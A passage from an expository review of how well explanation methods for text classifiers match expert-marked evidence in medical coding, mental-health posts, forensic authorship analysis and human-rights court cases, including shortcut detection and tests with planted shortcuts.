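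AttInGrad reached the same F1 of 0.42 without this training, which reduces the need for annotated evidence. Annotation is expensive and would have to be repeated for every new version of the codes. But as Beckh and colleagues point out, the cut-off for highlighting a token still came from annotated evidence in a separate set of 60 notes.

Edin and colleagues also tried three kinds of robustness training, meant to make the model ignore irrelevant words:

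- Input gradient regularization penalizes the model when tiny changes to the input would change its error a lot.
- Projected gradient descent looks for the small disturbance to the tokens' numbers that does the most damage, then trains the model to predict correctly despite it.
- Token masking finds a small part of the input, about 10%, that is enough for the prediction, and trains the model to give the same answer from that part alone.

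The first and third raised the F1 of Input×Gradient from 0.316 to about 0.33, and the second left it about the same. Results on a larger set of 242 notes were similar. None of the three made the model noticeably better or worse at coding. These gains are small compared with the gain from replacing attention with AttInGrad, and they don't show that the model now uses fewer irrelevant words. Edin and colleagues checked whether its attribution scores had become concentrated on fewer tokens, but the result was inconclusive.

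They also report a sufficiency score of 0.18 for AttInGrad with token masking and 0.42 for attention with supervised training, where lower is better. These scores come from two different models, and Edin's own work on normalized AOPC shows why such comparisons mislead. Within the supervised model, AttInGrad scored 0.34, so a fair estimate of its advantage over attention is much smaller.

### Perturbation methods on a single model

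Edin and colleagues ran the slower perturbation methods on only one model. LIME had an F1 of 0.36, occlusion 0.33 and Kernel SHAP 0.22. On the same model, AttInGrad scored 0.40, integrated gradients 0.34 and Input×Gradient 0.31.

LIME did slightly better than every purely gradient-based method, and it touched at least one token in 58% of the marked passages, compared with 55% for AttInGrad. With one model and 61 notes, these gaps could easily be due to chance, since the F1 of integrated gradients alone had a standard deviation of 0.03 between training runs. LIME's main drawback here is that it runs too slowly for any hospital to use in routine coding.

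Kernel SHAP had the lowest F1 of the three, but the highest area under the precision-recall curve of all the methods. The area under the curve covers every possible cut-off, whereas F1 uses only one. Kernel SHAP highlighted nothing in 30% of cases. A different cut-off might have changed its F1 rank, so the low F1 is weak evidence that its scores are bad.

### What it means to find the evidence in 80% of cases

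The F1 of 0.42 partly reflects differences that a working coder would not mind. For example, a coder can still check the code if the explanation highlights "hypertension" in a different sentence from the marked one. Beckh and colleagues therefore sorted the explanations by how useful they would be for finding the evidence. An exact match contains the same tokens as the coder's evidence. A proximate match overlaps every marked passage and has no stray tokens more than ten tokens from the evidence. A partial match overlaps some of the evidence but fails one of those conditions.

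Beckh and colleagues used AttInGrad on two of Edin and colleagues' models, one trained with supervised attention and one with input gradient regularization. For each model, they chose the training run with the best explanations. The 61 test notes gave 586 cases. They call these cases evidence spans but also count them as codes that the model predicted or missed, so each case is probably one code in one note with its marked evidence.

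The supervised model found at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases. Exact matches were much rarer. Both models produced one in only 49 cases (8%), mostly for well-defined terms such as "anemia", "osteoarthritis" and "GERD" (acid reflux disease).

Two of the researchers then read the complete misses and judged whether the highlighted words meant the same as the marked ones, as "obese" and "obesity" do. They accepted 46% of the misses for the supervised model and 53% for the other. Adding the accepted misses to the 80% suggests that the better model pointed to suitable words in nearly nine cases out of ten. This figure is optimistic because one correct token counts as success, and the readers had only basic medical knowledge and did not look at the context.

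The supervised model predicted only 374 of the 586 codes in the test (64%), so in at least 16% of cases the explanation highlighted correct evidence for a code that the model did not predict. Edin and colleagues reported an F1 for AttInGrad of 0.44 on codes that the model predicted and 0.36 on those it missed. For attention, the gap was wider (0.40 and 0.28), and attention highlighted nothing for 47% of the missed codes.

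By contrast, coders using the software would see highlights for every code the model suggests, including wrong ones. Neither study could score the highlights for wrong codes, because nobody marks evidence for a code that does not apply. Beckh and colleagues recommend at least reporting how many there are. A persuasive highlight beside a wrong code may be the most harmful kind of explanation in this setting, and the 80% figure does not cover it.

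The model's confidence is little help in spotting bad highlights. The supervised model gave an average probability of 0.61 to codes with an exact match and 0.47 to codes with no match, but the probabilities in the two groups overlapped heavily. Models also missed more codes when they highlighted fewer words. One likely reason is that the gradient of a probability shrinks as the probability approaches 0, so fewer tokens reach the cut-off.

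### Drugs, repeats and capital letters

Some of the mismatches point to faults in the highlighting rather than in the model. For example, the program splits "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA", written in capitals, into nine pieces, and neither model's explanation picked out the right ones. In other cases, the highlight may cover only "pirin" in "aspirin". Converting capitals to lowercase and always highlighting whole words could fix much of this.

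Models also tend to highlight repeated mentions of a diagnosis, which lowers precision when the coder marked only enough evidence to justify the code.

Other mismatches may show what the model learned. For hypertension, an explanation sometimes highlighted "ACE", from the name of a class of blood pressure drugs, and for shingles it highlighted the antiviral drug acyclovir. For depressive disorder, it highlighted "anxiety" as well as "depression". Beckh and colleagues regard such words as doubtful evidence, since doctors prescribe many drugs for more than one condition, and a prescription that follows a diagnosis does not explain it.

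But if the model does use the drug's name, the highlight is faithful and reveals a shortcut. Comparing the highlights with a coder's marks cannot distinguish a shortcut from an error in the explanation. A developer could check by replacing the drug's name with an unrelated drug's name while keeping "hypertension", then restoring the original name and replacing "hypertension" instead.

### Ten models, ten sets of evidence

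A coder sees highlights from one trained model, but another training run with the same data and design would have produced somewhat different ones. Beckh, Heuser and Rüping (2025, revised 2026) tried to make use of this variation in *Complete Evidence Extraction with Model Ensembles*. They took ten models that differed only in their random seed, found each one's evidence with AttInGrad, and highlighted every token that appeared in at least one model's evidence. They compared these highlights with the evidence marked by coders who had been asked to mark everything relevant.

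| Training | Recall, single model | Recall, ten models | Precision, single model | Precision, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient regularization | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Supervised with coders' evidence | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

The combined models found much more of the evidence than the best single model, raising recall by 0.16 for the first kind of training and 0.22 for the second. Most of the gain came from the first few models, with the second alone adding about 0.1. With four models, even the worst combination beat the best single model.

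Precision fell by about as much as recall rose, so F1, calculated from these averages, barely changed. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how serious it is to miss a passage. The ten models together highlighted only about ten or eleven tokens per case, which a coder can read in seconds. Some of the tokens counted as wrong were valid evidence that the coders had overlooked, so true precision is probably higher.

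The recall figures come from only 17 cases, because few test notes had complete evidence with more than one marked passage per code. The overlap between models is better supported, because it was similar on the full test set. On average, the tokens that two models both highlighted made up 52% to 57% of all the tokens that either highlighted. For example, two models that each highlight six tokens and share four of them have an overlap of 50%.

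A passage without a highlight may therefore still support the code, and a model trained with a different seed might have highlighted it. All ten explanations may still be faithful, because equally accurate models can rely on different words. But AttInGrad includes attention, which sometimes shifts to punctuation from one run to the next, so the explanation method may cause some of the variation. Masking a token that only one of two models highlights would help separate these causes, because if the models really rely on different words, the masking should affect their predictions differently.

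The combined highlights are best treated as a way to search for evidence, not as an explanation of any one model's prediction. An auditor who wants to know why the installed model assigned a code would need that model's own scores. Even ten models can all miss the same evidence. For the code of a rare tumour, nearly all of them highlighted parts of the marked phrase "glomus vagale tumor" or related words, but none highlighted "tumor". The researchers suggest that the word appears with too many codes to help distinguish between them. A coder marks it because it describes the disease, but a model can predict the code using only the words that distinguish this disease from others.

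### What professional coders make of the highlights

Researchers can avoid disputes over exact wording by asking coders to judge the highlights directly. In an early example, *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, an attention-based model produced more "highly informative" snippets than the other methods tested. A much simpler method based on cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are, also did well.

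Kim and colleagues ran a far larger test with 3,813 predicted codes. For each code, raters saw one snippet that a model had chosen by attention and one from a simpler linear model trained to imitate the first model's predictions. The raters did not know which was which. The table shows the share of snippets that the raters considered informative or highly informative.

| Raters | Attention | Linear imitation |
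|---|---|---|
| Six professional coders | 62% | 9% |
| Two people without coding experience | 80% | 57% |

Both groups preferred the attention snippets, but the lay raters scored the linear model's snippets far too highly. Even among the attention snippets, only 39% of those that at least one group rated highly informative were rated that way by both. A hospital that tested explanations on staff without coding experience would get a misleadingly good result.

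The linear model gives a word the same weight in every note, so it cannot account for context. It also performed worse at coding, with an F1 of 0.46 against 0.59 for the original model. Its poor ratings are therefore unsurprising, and they provide little evidence about LIME, which fits a new linear model to each document.

Even the 62% may overstate how well attention finds the relevant words. Each snippet consisted of the four consecutive words with the highest average score, plus five words on either side. In one example from Kim and colleagues, for tooth decay, the four highest-scoring words were "and right heart catheterization". The only relevant words, "multiple dental extractions", were among the surrounding words. A coder could reasonably call that snippet informative even though the method had given its highest scores to the wrong procedure. The surrounding words give coders useful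 context, but they make the ratings a weaker test of the scores.

Kim and colleagues did not measure whether the snippets made coders faster or more accurate. They also used only codes that both models had predicted, which probably left out many of the harder ones.

### Models that write down their evidence

Some newer coding systems produce the evidence as text instead of scoring each token. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to quote a passage from the note and give the code it supports before moving to the next passage. They trained it first on about 200,000 short pieces of evidence paired with codes, then on 248 full documents.

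Nearly 99% of the passages the model quoted appear word for word in the notes, so it rarely invents evidence. On MDACE, 74.5% of its evidence overlapped at least slightly with the coders' evidence. For 54.2%, the shared tokens made up more than half of all the tokens in the two passages combined. When the model was trained without the short pieces of evidence, these figures fell to 67.1% and 47.0%.

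The 74.5% is not directly comparable to the 80% that Beckh and colleagues found with AttInGrad, because they used only discharge summaries and an older version of the codes, and they picked the training runs with the best explanations. The language model's clearest advantage is that it quotes readable passages, while a heat map may highlight half a word.

Agreement with coders measures plausibility, although Zhang and colleagues describe MDACE as a benchmark for the faithfulness of evidence. Their model learned from coders' evidence, so it would tend to quote similar passages whether or not it used them to choose codes. Writing the evidence first does seem to help the model choose codes. With only the full documents for training, it raised the coding F1 from 0.37 to 0.44. The model may be using the quoted passages, or the annotated evidence may have taught it more about coding. Replacing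 a quoted passage with an unrelated one before the model writes the code would test this more directly.

A language model can also find evidence for codes that another program assigned. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) found such passages highly plausible and used those from Google's Gemini 2 Flash to train coding models. This costs less than having human coders mark the evidence. But the passages would not show how the other program chose its codes, because the language model is given only the note and the code.

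### Predictions that no passage states

Clinical notes record diagnoses, but they can't record whether a patient will later die. A physician can mark worrying findings, but those marks are also predictions and may be wrong. *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support* (2024) compares what explanation methods found relevant for predicting deaths in intensive care with one physician's opinion. Agreement would make the model more believable to doctors. Disagreement would be hard to interpret, because the model might be using a real warning sign that the physician overlooked, or a shortcut such as a phrase that staff use only after stopping active treatment.

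When a dataset has no marked passages, researchers often rely on deletion tests. *Ensemble transformer with post-hoc explanations for depression emotion and severity detection* (Islam, Haque and colleagues, 2026) explains a classifier that sorts social media posts into four levels of depression, from minimal to severe. A related classifier detects eight emotions, such as hopelessness. Both combine four language models and have an F1 of nearly 0.8, averaged over the categories. The posts are much shorter than hospital notes, so LIME is practical.

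Masking the five words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted severity by 0.11 on average, and masking the top ten lowered it by 0.21. For predicted emotions, the falls were 0.13 and 0.25. Posts in the emotion dataset average about 120 words, so ten words are roughly 8% of a post. Without a comparison with masking ten random words, it is hard to know how much of the effect is due to LIME's choice. Deleting LIME's top ten words lowered the severity probability by 0.24, while replacing them with a marker for unknown words lowered it by 0.19.

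Islam and colleagues also ran LIME five times on each post to test whether its explanations were consistent. On average, any two runs shared about eight of their top ten words, but the order of the words varied more. A clinician might use such a post to judge suicide risk, and two different words out of ten could change their impression considerably.

These tests examine the classifier, so they cannot show that the words are clinically meaningful. In one post, LIME highlighted "never wake" as a reason for predicting severe depression, and a psychiatrist would probably accept that reason. Posts with indirect wording, such as "nothing feels right", had weaker and less consistent scores. Islam and colleagues advise clinicians to treat the highlights as supportive rather than definitive, because LIME may not reflect the model's reasoning.

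### Why court decisions are harder to match

AttInGrad's agreement with coders can be roughly compared with the results for human rights cases, because F1 and Cohen's kappa are almost equal when marked words are very rare. Its F1 of 0.42 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.41. The best explanations of the Strasbourg classifiers tested by Xu and colleagues had a mean kappa of about 0.12 with a lawyer's marks. Those explanations used integrated gradients. The same method had an F1 of 0.32 on medical notes, which is lower than AttInGrad's but still well over twice as high as the Strasbourg result.

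The main reason is probably the difference between the two tasks. As Zhang and colleagues put it, medical coding standardizes what doctors have already documented, so the note usually contains the answer in other words. A court has to decide whether the facts amount to a violation, a judgment that the facts themselves do not state.

The same difference affects training. Many notes that contain "hypertension" have the code I10 and many others don't, so a model can learn the link between a word and a label. A court case has only one outcome per article for a text of thousands of words, and the combination of facts that produced it may never occur again. With so little guidance, a model can more easily learn shortcuts, and even a perfect explanation of a shortcut will differ from a lawyer's explanation of the case.

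Experts also agree with each other more in medicine. Before discussing their marks, the coders who looked for enough evidence had an agreement of 0.53, compared with 0.24 for the two human rights lawyers. The explanations reached a larger share of the experts' own agreement in medicine (0.41 of 0.53) than in law (0.12 of 0.24). The coders' figure is based on three records, so the exact shares mean little, but disagreement between experts does not seem to explain the whole gap between medicine and law.

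High agreement in coding is also easier to achieve than it appears, because a program could find "hypertension" or "HTN" by searching the note for the code's title and common abbreviations, without using any classifier. Beckh and colleagues suggest that simple rules could handle part of the task. Random scores are therefore too weak a baseline, and a keyword search would be better. If AttInGrad only matched such a search, we would learn very little about the model from its agreement with coders.

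The contrast seems to depend more on the task than on whether the text is legal or medical. Explanations agreed fairly well with law students on Indian appeals, where the text included some of the judge's own conclusions. A medical prediction such as death in intensive care has no stated answer, much like a court case. MDACE could be used to test this idea within medicine. If it is right, agreement should be high for codes such as I10, whose evidence is worded in only a few ways, and much lower for codes such as a history of smoking.

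## What can be checked in forensic text, such as disputed authorship?

Researchers usually know for certain who wrote each text in their test data, so they can check whether a classifier's prediction is correct. They have no ground truth for its explanation, not even a disputed one. A lawyer can mark the facts that decide a case, and a medical coder can mark the word "hypertension", but nobody can mark the words that reveal who wrote a letter. Researchers have therefore had to look for indirect checks.

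### A known author but no marked passages

Setzu, Corbara and colleagues distinguish three tasks in *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications* (2023). In authorship attribution, a classifier picks the most likely author from a list of candidates. In authorship verification, it decides whether a particular person wrote a text. In same-authorship verification, it decides whether two texts have the same author, who may be unknown. Investigators may also want to know where an anonymous writer comes from, which linguists infer from regional words and spellings.

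Classifiers for these tasks mostly rely on small, unconscious habits in a writer's use of punctuation, prepositions and short sequences of letters. A single habit is weak evidence of authorship. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, gives the example of the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, whose manifesto shared twelve expressions with his other writings, including "at any rate" and "presumably". Many people use each of these expressions, and only the combination pointed to Kaczynski, so a linguist could not pick out one word that identified him.

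Even the authorship label may become less certain. Mikros warns that people now use language models to draft text, hide their own style or imitate someone else's, so a document may not have a single human author.

### Exact scores that still mislead

Setzu and colleagues tested explanations on 2,729 ten-sentence excerpts of medieval Latin by five authors, including Dante and Boccaccio. One of their classifiers is a linear model based on the frequencies of 1,000 two- or three-character sequences. In a linear model, a feature's weight times its value is exactly what that feature contributes to the model's score, so these explanations are faithful by construction.

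The letter pair "ae" had the largest weight in deciding whether two excerpts share an author. If it is much more common in one excerpt than the other, the model leans strongly towards predicting different authors. Setzu and colleagues connect this to a medieval spelling change, in which scholars began to write "e" for the older "ae". The spelling is a sensible clue to authorship, but a copyist or modern editor may have chosen it, in which case the model would be detecting a difference between editions instead of authors.

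When the researchers removed the sequences in order of weight, the model became useless after very few removals, much sooner than with random orders. Yet the explanations of four individual pairs looked contradictory. Many of the ten sequences shown did not occur in those pairs, and others had high or low values regardless of whether the authors were the same. The other 990 sequences had determined the model's decisions, so a short list of top scores can mislead even when every score is correct.

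Setzu and colleagues also trained a neural network, which identified the right author for 98% of the test excerpts. To find out what it had learned, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, on its internal numbers, much like the concept detectors used on human rights cases. One probe could tell letters from literary works with 98% accuracy, which they treat as a warning that the network may rely on genre. However, probing shows what information is present, not whether the network uses it. A network that identifies these authors well will reveal the genre of their texts anyway, because three of the five authors appear in only one of the two genres.

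Setzu and colleagues conclude that current explanations are "still largely insufficient" for scholars.

### Tweets and dialects

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Authorship Attribution of Short Texts* (Shrestha, Sierra and colleagues, 2017) attributes tweets with a network that reads short character sequences, and estimates how much each fragment mattered to the prediction. Standard LIME suits such a network badly because it scores whole words, while the network may be responding to a missing apostrophe or a doubled exclamation mark. LIME also relies on copies of the text with some words masked, and a tweet of ten different words allows only 1,024 of them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Authorship Attribution on Social Media* (Theofilo, Padilha and colleagues, 2022) adapts LIME to score the classifier's own input units and to cope with the small number of copies. The adapted method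 explains the classifier in finer detail, but it can't establish that the highlighted fragments are typical of the author.

Dialect offers a better outside check, because linguists have long recorded which words belong to which region. Roemling, Scherrer and Miletić (2024), in *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics*, trained classifiers on German-language posts, averaging 11.5 tokens, from Jodel, an anonymous app that records each user's location. Accuracy was about 75% for three countries (33% by chance), 58% when the researchers split Germany in two (25% by chance), and 48% when they split it in three (20% by chance).

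They explained the predictions by occlusion and kept the five words with the largest effect in each post. For each region, they then listed the 100 words with the highest average effect and inspected the lists by hand. Many of the words matched known regional usage. The Austrian list included "Matura" (the school-leaving exam) and "Jus" (law studies), and the list for northern Germany had several forms of "gucken" (to look), which earlier research places in central and northern Germany. On average, 14% of the words were place names or similar local references.

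The check is less independent than it seems. Roemling and colleagues discarded every word that had come up as an explanation for more than one region, so the lists were bound to look regional even if the classifiers also used other things. They also did not compare the lists with a simple count of the words most concentrated in each region. Such a count would probably find "Matura" without any classifier. They explained only correct predictions, although they acknowledge that forensic work needs to focus on the wrong and difficult ones.

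Place names can be poor evidence of where an author is from. Someone in Hamburg can write about Vienna, and a kidnapper can mention a city to mislead the police. An investigator who finds "Wien" at the top of an explanation could test the classifier by replacing it with "Hamburg", as in the Swiss test with court names.

### Describing style in words

Many recent authorship models turn each text into a long list of numbers and match texts whose lists are similar. *IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool for exploring such a model. The user sees a map on which authors with similar numbers lie close together, and zooms in on the area around the unknown author. The language model GPT-4o then describes the style shared by up to ten authors in that area, and a separate program lists their most frequent grammatical features. The tool can highlight examples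 of each feature in the texts.

Three graduate students tested the tool by judging whether the model had picked the right author from three candidates. Each did five tasks with the tool and five with fixed descriptions written in advance. The style features they chose as relevant overlapped by 38% when they used the tool and 3% when they used the fixed descriptions, but they were right in 13 of 15 tasks either way. They were less confident when the model was wrong only when they used the tool.

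The overlap shows that the students found the same features plausible. It is little evidence of how the authorship model works, because GPT-4o describes the texts without access to the model's calculation. Alshomary and colleagues accept that the explanations "might not be faithful" and suggest editing the highlighted features to see whether the prediction changes.

In the paper's own example, the tool attributes the match between the mystery author and the chosen candidate to exclamation marks, expressions of uncertainty, direct address and quotation. But both people write about programming and Android phones, while the other candidates write about subjects such as gaming hardware and racism. A tool that looks only for shared style will not report this overlap in subject.

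### Is it the author or the topic?

A model that relies on topic to identify writers can do very well in tests and then attribute a threatening letter to the wrong person because the letter concerns that person's favourite subject. *The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) presents a test designed to expose this problem. It uses *Guardian* articles by twelve writers, divided into two groups of six. In one run, the model might train on politics articles by the first group and society articles by the second. The topics are then switched, so the model must identify writers in the first group from society articles and writers in the second from politics articles.

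A model that relies on topic will tend to choose an author from the wrong group, because that group's training texts cover the topic. If the model only fails to distinguish similar styles, its mistakes should fall in both groups. If mistakes were random, 55% would fall in the wrong group, since it contains six of the eleven wrong authors. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages.

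| What the model uses | Right author | Wrong author, same group | Wrong author, other group | Share of mistakes in other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 79% |
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 59% |
| Part-of-speech sequences and style measures | 79.6% | 8.4% | 12.1% | 59% |
| BERT with a newly trained final layer | 33.1% | 19.9% | 47.0% | 70% |
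| Guessing | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 55% |

Topic had little effect on the mistakes made with part-of-speech sequences, which record only grammatical patterns such as an adjective followed by a noun, but it affected word sequences much more. An ordinary test on unfamiliar topics would not have revealed this, because word sequences scored higher on it (77.7%) than part-of-speech sequences (71.0%). BERT's poor result is specific to a setup in which the researchers trained only the last layer on a small number of articles, and it doesn't indicate how current language models would perform.

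Hiding the less common words also helps. When Altakrori and colleagues replaced the letters of those words with asterisks, the word-sequence model attributed 15.3% of articles to the wrong group, down from 29.6%.

The test doesn't score individual words, but it can cast doubt on a heat map. If most of a model's mistakes follow the topic, a heat map that colours only commas and prepositions is probably incomplete. But investigators can rarely run the test on an actual case, because it needs writing by every candidate on the same topics.

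### What a forensic expert should report

Instead of attribution scores, forensic science increasingly asks for a likelihood ratio, which Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, define as

likelihood ratio = p(evidence if the prosecution is right) / p(evidence if the defence is right)

In an authorship case, the prosecution might argue that the suspect wrote the letter and the defence that someone else did. The ratio changes the odds between these claims:

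odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose the likelihood ratio is 50, and the other evidence puts the odds that the suspect wrote the letter at 1 to 100. Multiplying the two gives odds of 1 to 2, so it is still more likely that someone else wrote it. The expert supplies only the ratio, because the starting odds depend on evidence that is for the judge or jury to weigh. An expert who declares that the suspect wrote the letter is therefore exceeding the expert's role. The Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes are among the bodies that support this approach.

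The numerator of the likelihood ratio reflects how similar the texts are, and the denominator reflects how typical their shared features are of other writers. A heat map may highlight "presumably" in both texts, but a reader can't tell from the colour whether one writer in three uses the word or one in ten thousand. The classifier may have taken this frequency into account, but the explanation doesn't show it.

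A classifier's output can sometimes be converted into a likelihood ratio. If a model trained on equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs outputs 0.87 for same authorship, the ratio is 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. This conversion is valid only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 87% of the pairs with that score, in a similarly balanced set, share an author. Attribution scores can't be used to check this, because they only divide the 0.87 among parts of the input.

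Ghatpande and colleagues tested likelihood ratios on pairs of blog posts by 2,287 Japanese writers, each post about 1,000 characters long. They measured the errors with a cost that penalizes confident mistakes heavily:

cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) for same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) for different-author pairs]

A system that always outputs a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1 provides no information and has a log-likelihood-ratio cost of 1, while a perfect system has a cost of 0. The best combination of methods reached 0.325. Its worst error on a pair of texts by different authors was an LR of about 65 in favour of a shared author.

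For one pair of texts by the same author, the ratio was about 10²⁸, which the researchers call implausibly large because it exceeds typical values even for DNA. They print part of one text with the writer's distinctive character sequences in red and point out its constant commas. These striking features make the match easy to believe, but they don't justify a ratio that large.

### Would a highlighted text help in court?

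US federal judges use the *Daubert* standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit. According to Mikros, they consider whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it. For authorship analysis, this means testing the method on texts whose authors are known and publishing the error rates.

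Those trials also determine how much weight a conclusion deserves. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) describes a listener, Alice, who hears an expert, Bert, report an "identification". If she knows nothing about Bert's record, she might reasonably assign his conclusion a likelihood ratio of only 4. If Bert has reported an identification in 80% of tests where the samples share a source and 2% of tests where they don't, her ratio should approach 40 when there are many tests, but stay well below that when there are only a few.

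The texts used in testing must also resemble those in the case. Ghatpande and colleagues compared blogs with blogs, and they expect worse results when the types of text differ, such as when an investigator has to compare an email with social media posts.

Highlighted text doesn't show a classifier's error rate or whether it is calibrated, but it can help find faults. If a place name or the subject of the letter is strongly highlighted, a defence expert knows what to change in a follow-up test. Roemling and colleagues also suggest that a linguist could use the extracted words as leads for a manual analysis, even if a court would not admit the classifier.

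Another option is to build more of the explanation into the model. Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025), in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, compute a similarity score from features that a reader can trace to the text, then train a neural network to correct the score's errors. If the readable features give 0.60 and the correction adds 0.05, most of the final score has a faithful explanation. If the correction adds 0.30, much of the score lacks one, but the court can see how much.

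## When an explanation and an expert disagree, is the model, the method or the expert at fault?

Suppose a heat map of the custody case highlights the name of the regional court, while a human rights lawyer has marked the eleven months in detention and the four extensions. If the model relied on the court's name, the model is at fault. Otherwise, the explanation method is at fault for highlighting it. The lawyer can also be at fault. If the heat map had instead highlighted a paragraph about the applicant's failing health, a second lawyer might have said that the first should have marked that paragraph.

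The agreement score is low in all of these situations, and several faults can occur together. Researchers can separate the faults by changing the model, the method or the reference answer one at a time. They can also set up the experiment so that they know in advance what the model uses.

### Paragraph numbers and the word "represented"

T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, found a clear case of a faulty model. They used the 2019 dataset of Strasbourg judgments, in which Namazov and colleagues later found thousands of wrong labels. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations, 2,608 were actually inadmissible.

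When the Court writes up an inadmissible case, the facts almost always begin with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In other cases, this information is in an earlier section, which the dataset leaves out. The word "represented" therefore appears in 68% of the non-violations but 17% of the violations. The earlier section also uses up the first few paragraph numbers, so the first number in the text averages 1.8 for non-violations and 6.1 for violations.

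A classifier based on LEGAL-BERT averaged an F1 of 81.2 out of 100 across the two outcomes in this data. When the researchers removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its F1 fell to 51.2, about what guessing would score. The classifier therefore depended heavily on the numbers, which no lawyer would consider. Some inadmissible cases are too short to have numbered paragraphs, so the classifier may have treated missing numbers as a sign of inadmissibility.

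A new classifier trained without the numbers did just as well, with an F1 of 82.7, because the data contained other clues. T.Y.S.S and colleagues computed integrated gradients for such models and found that very simple models also used many of the highest-scoring words to predict the outcome. When they inserted "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation, the prediction flipped, although they do not report how often this worked. The heat maps also highlighted the beginnings of sentences. The researchers suspect that the model was using the number of sentences, since cases with violations averaged 55 sentences and those without averaged 35.

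Integrated gradients helped reveal a real fault that the F1 scores had not shown, but the proof came from editing the text.

### Training a model to ignore shortcuts

T.Y.S.S and colleagues then tried to correct the model. To find suspicious words, they trained small decision trees, which classify a case by checking for a few words in turn. They removed the words the trees used, trained new trees and repeated the process. A legal expert then sorted the collected words into legally relevant and spurious. For predicting whether there was any violation, the spurious words included "represented", "practising", "lawyer" and "national".

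Next, they added small networks that try to guess the country, the length of the document and the presence of spurious words from the classifier's internal numbers. Training adjusts those internal numbers to minimize

error on the outcome − λ × error of the guesses

where λ sets how much the second part counts. The classifier must therefore predict the outcome while making the guesses fail.

The table shows how well integrated gradients matched the paragraphs an expert had marked. The scores are R-precision, the percentage of the top-ranked paragraphs that the expert also marked.

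| Model | Any violation | Articles invoked | Articles violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 28.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Original classifier | 29.7 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| Trained without paragraph numbers | 31.5 | 41.5 | 41.9 |
| Also trained to ignore country, length and spurious words | 34.5 | 44.8 | 46.0 |

Within each column, the explanation method and the expert's marks stayed the same and only the model changed, so the original model probably caused some of the disagreement. The effect is modest. For the articles invoked, agreement rose from 4% to 13% of the way from chance to a perfect match, and each score has a standard error of about three points. The last two columns come from a dataset that contains only admissible cases, so inadmissible cases did not cause their gains.

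The expert's marks cannot explain all the remaining disagreement. On the same 50 cases with invoked articles, Chalkidis and colleagues' model, which selects its own paragraphs, matched 53.6% of the expert's choices, so a closer match is possible. T.Y.S.S and colleagues suspect that their corrected model came to rely on subtler shortcuts. Integrated gradients may also have misidentified what the model used, and their experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

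The correction also depends on one expert's view of which words are spurious. She counted a word as relevant only if it could play a part in legal reasoning on its own. The list of spurious words for predicting violated articles includes "arrested" and "detained". In the custody case, a lawyer could argue that "detained" is highly relevant, and a model that learned to ignore it might lose useful evidence along with the spurious cues.

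*Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives another example of a faulty legal model. Substituting a few characters reversed a prediction by LEGAL-BERT, although the meaning was essentially unchanged. The paper also reports that the words deciding the predictions were mainly punctuation marks and function words such as "of". The reversal is direct evidence against the model. The list of words is weaker evidence, because attention on clinical notes also highlighted punctuation in runs where attention was a poor guide to the predictions.

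### Planting the answer

Researchers can test the explanation method instead of the model by training a model on data with a shortcut they designed. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added 20% more examples, containing artificial tokens, to datasets of movie reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one token always means a positive label and another a negative one. In a harder version, both tokens appear and their order determines the label.

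A test on new texts containing the planted tokens showed that the models had learned the rule. Every model was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the predictions, so a faithful explanation method should rank them first.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for movie reviews of about 200 tokens. The LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a text word by word.

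| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Input×Gradient, summed | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

On BERT, the plain gradient was nearly perfect with the L2 norm but missed most of the tokens with the mean. On the LSTM, the L2 version found only about half of an ordered pair, and Input×Gradient did much better. A method that passes the test on one type of network can therefore fail on another.

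The row for integrated gradients uses a favourable baseline, a mask token for BERT and an unknown-word token for the LSTM. For BERT on shorter reviews with an ordered pair, the score was 0.71 with mask tokens, 0.31 with a zero embedding and 0.14 with padding tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended the zero embedding for text. Bastings and colleagues found that integrated gradients with that baseline did no better, even with 1,000 steps, than Input×Gradient, which needs one step. A developer who used the zero embedding could miss a shortcut that determines every prediction and wrongly conclude that the model was sound.

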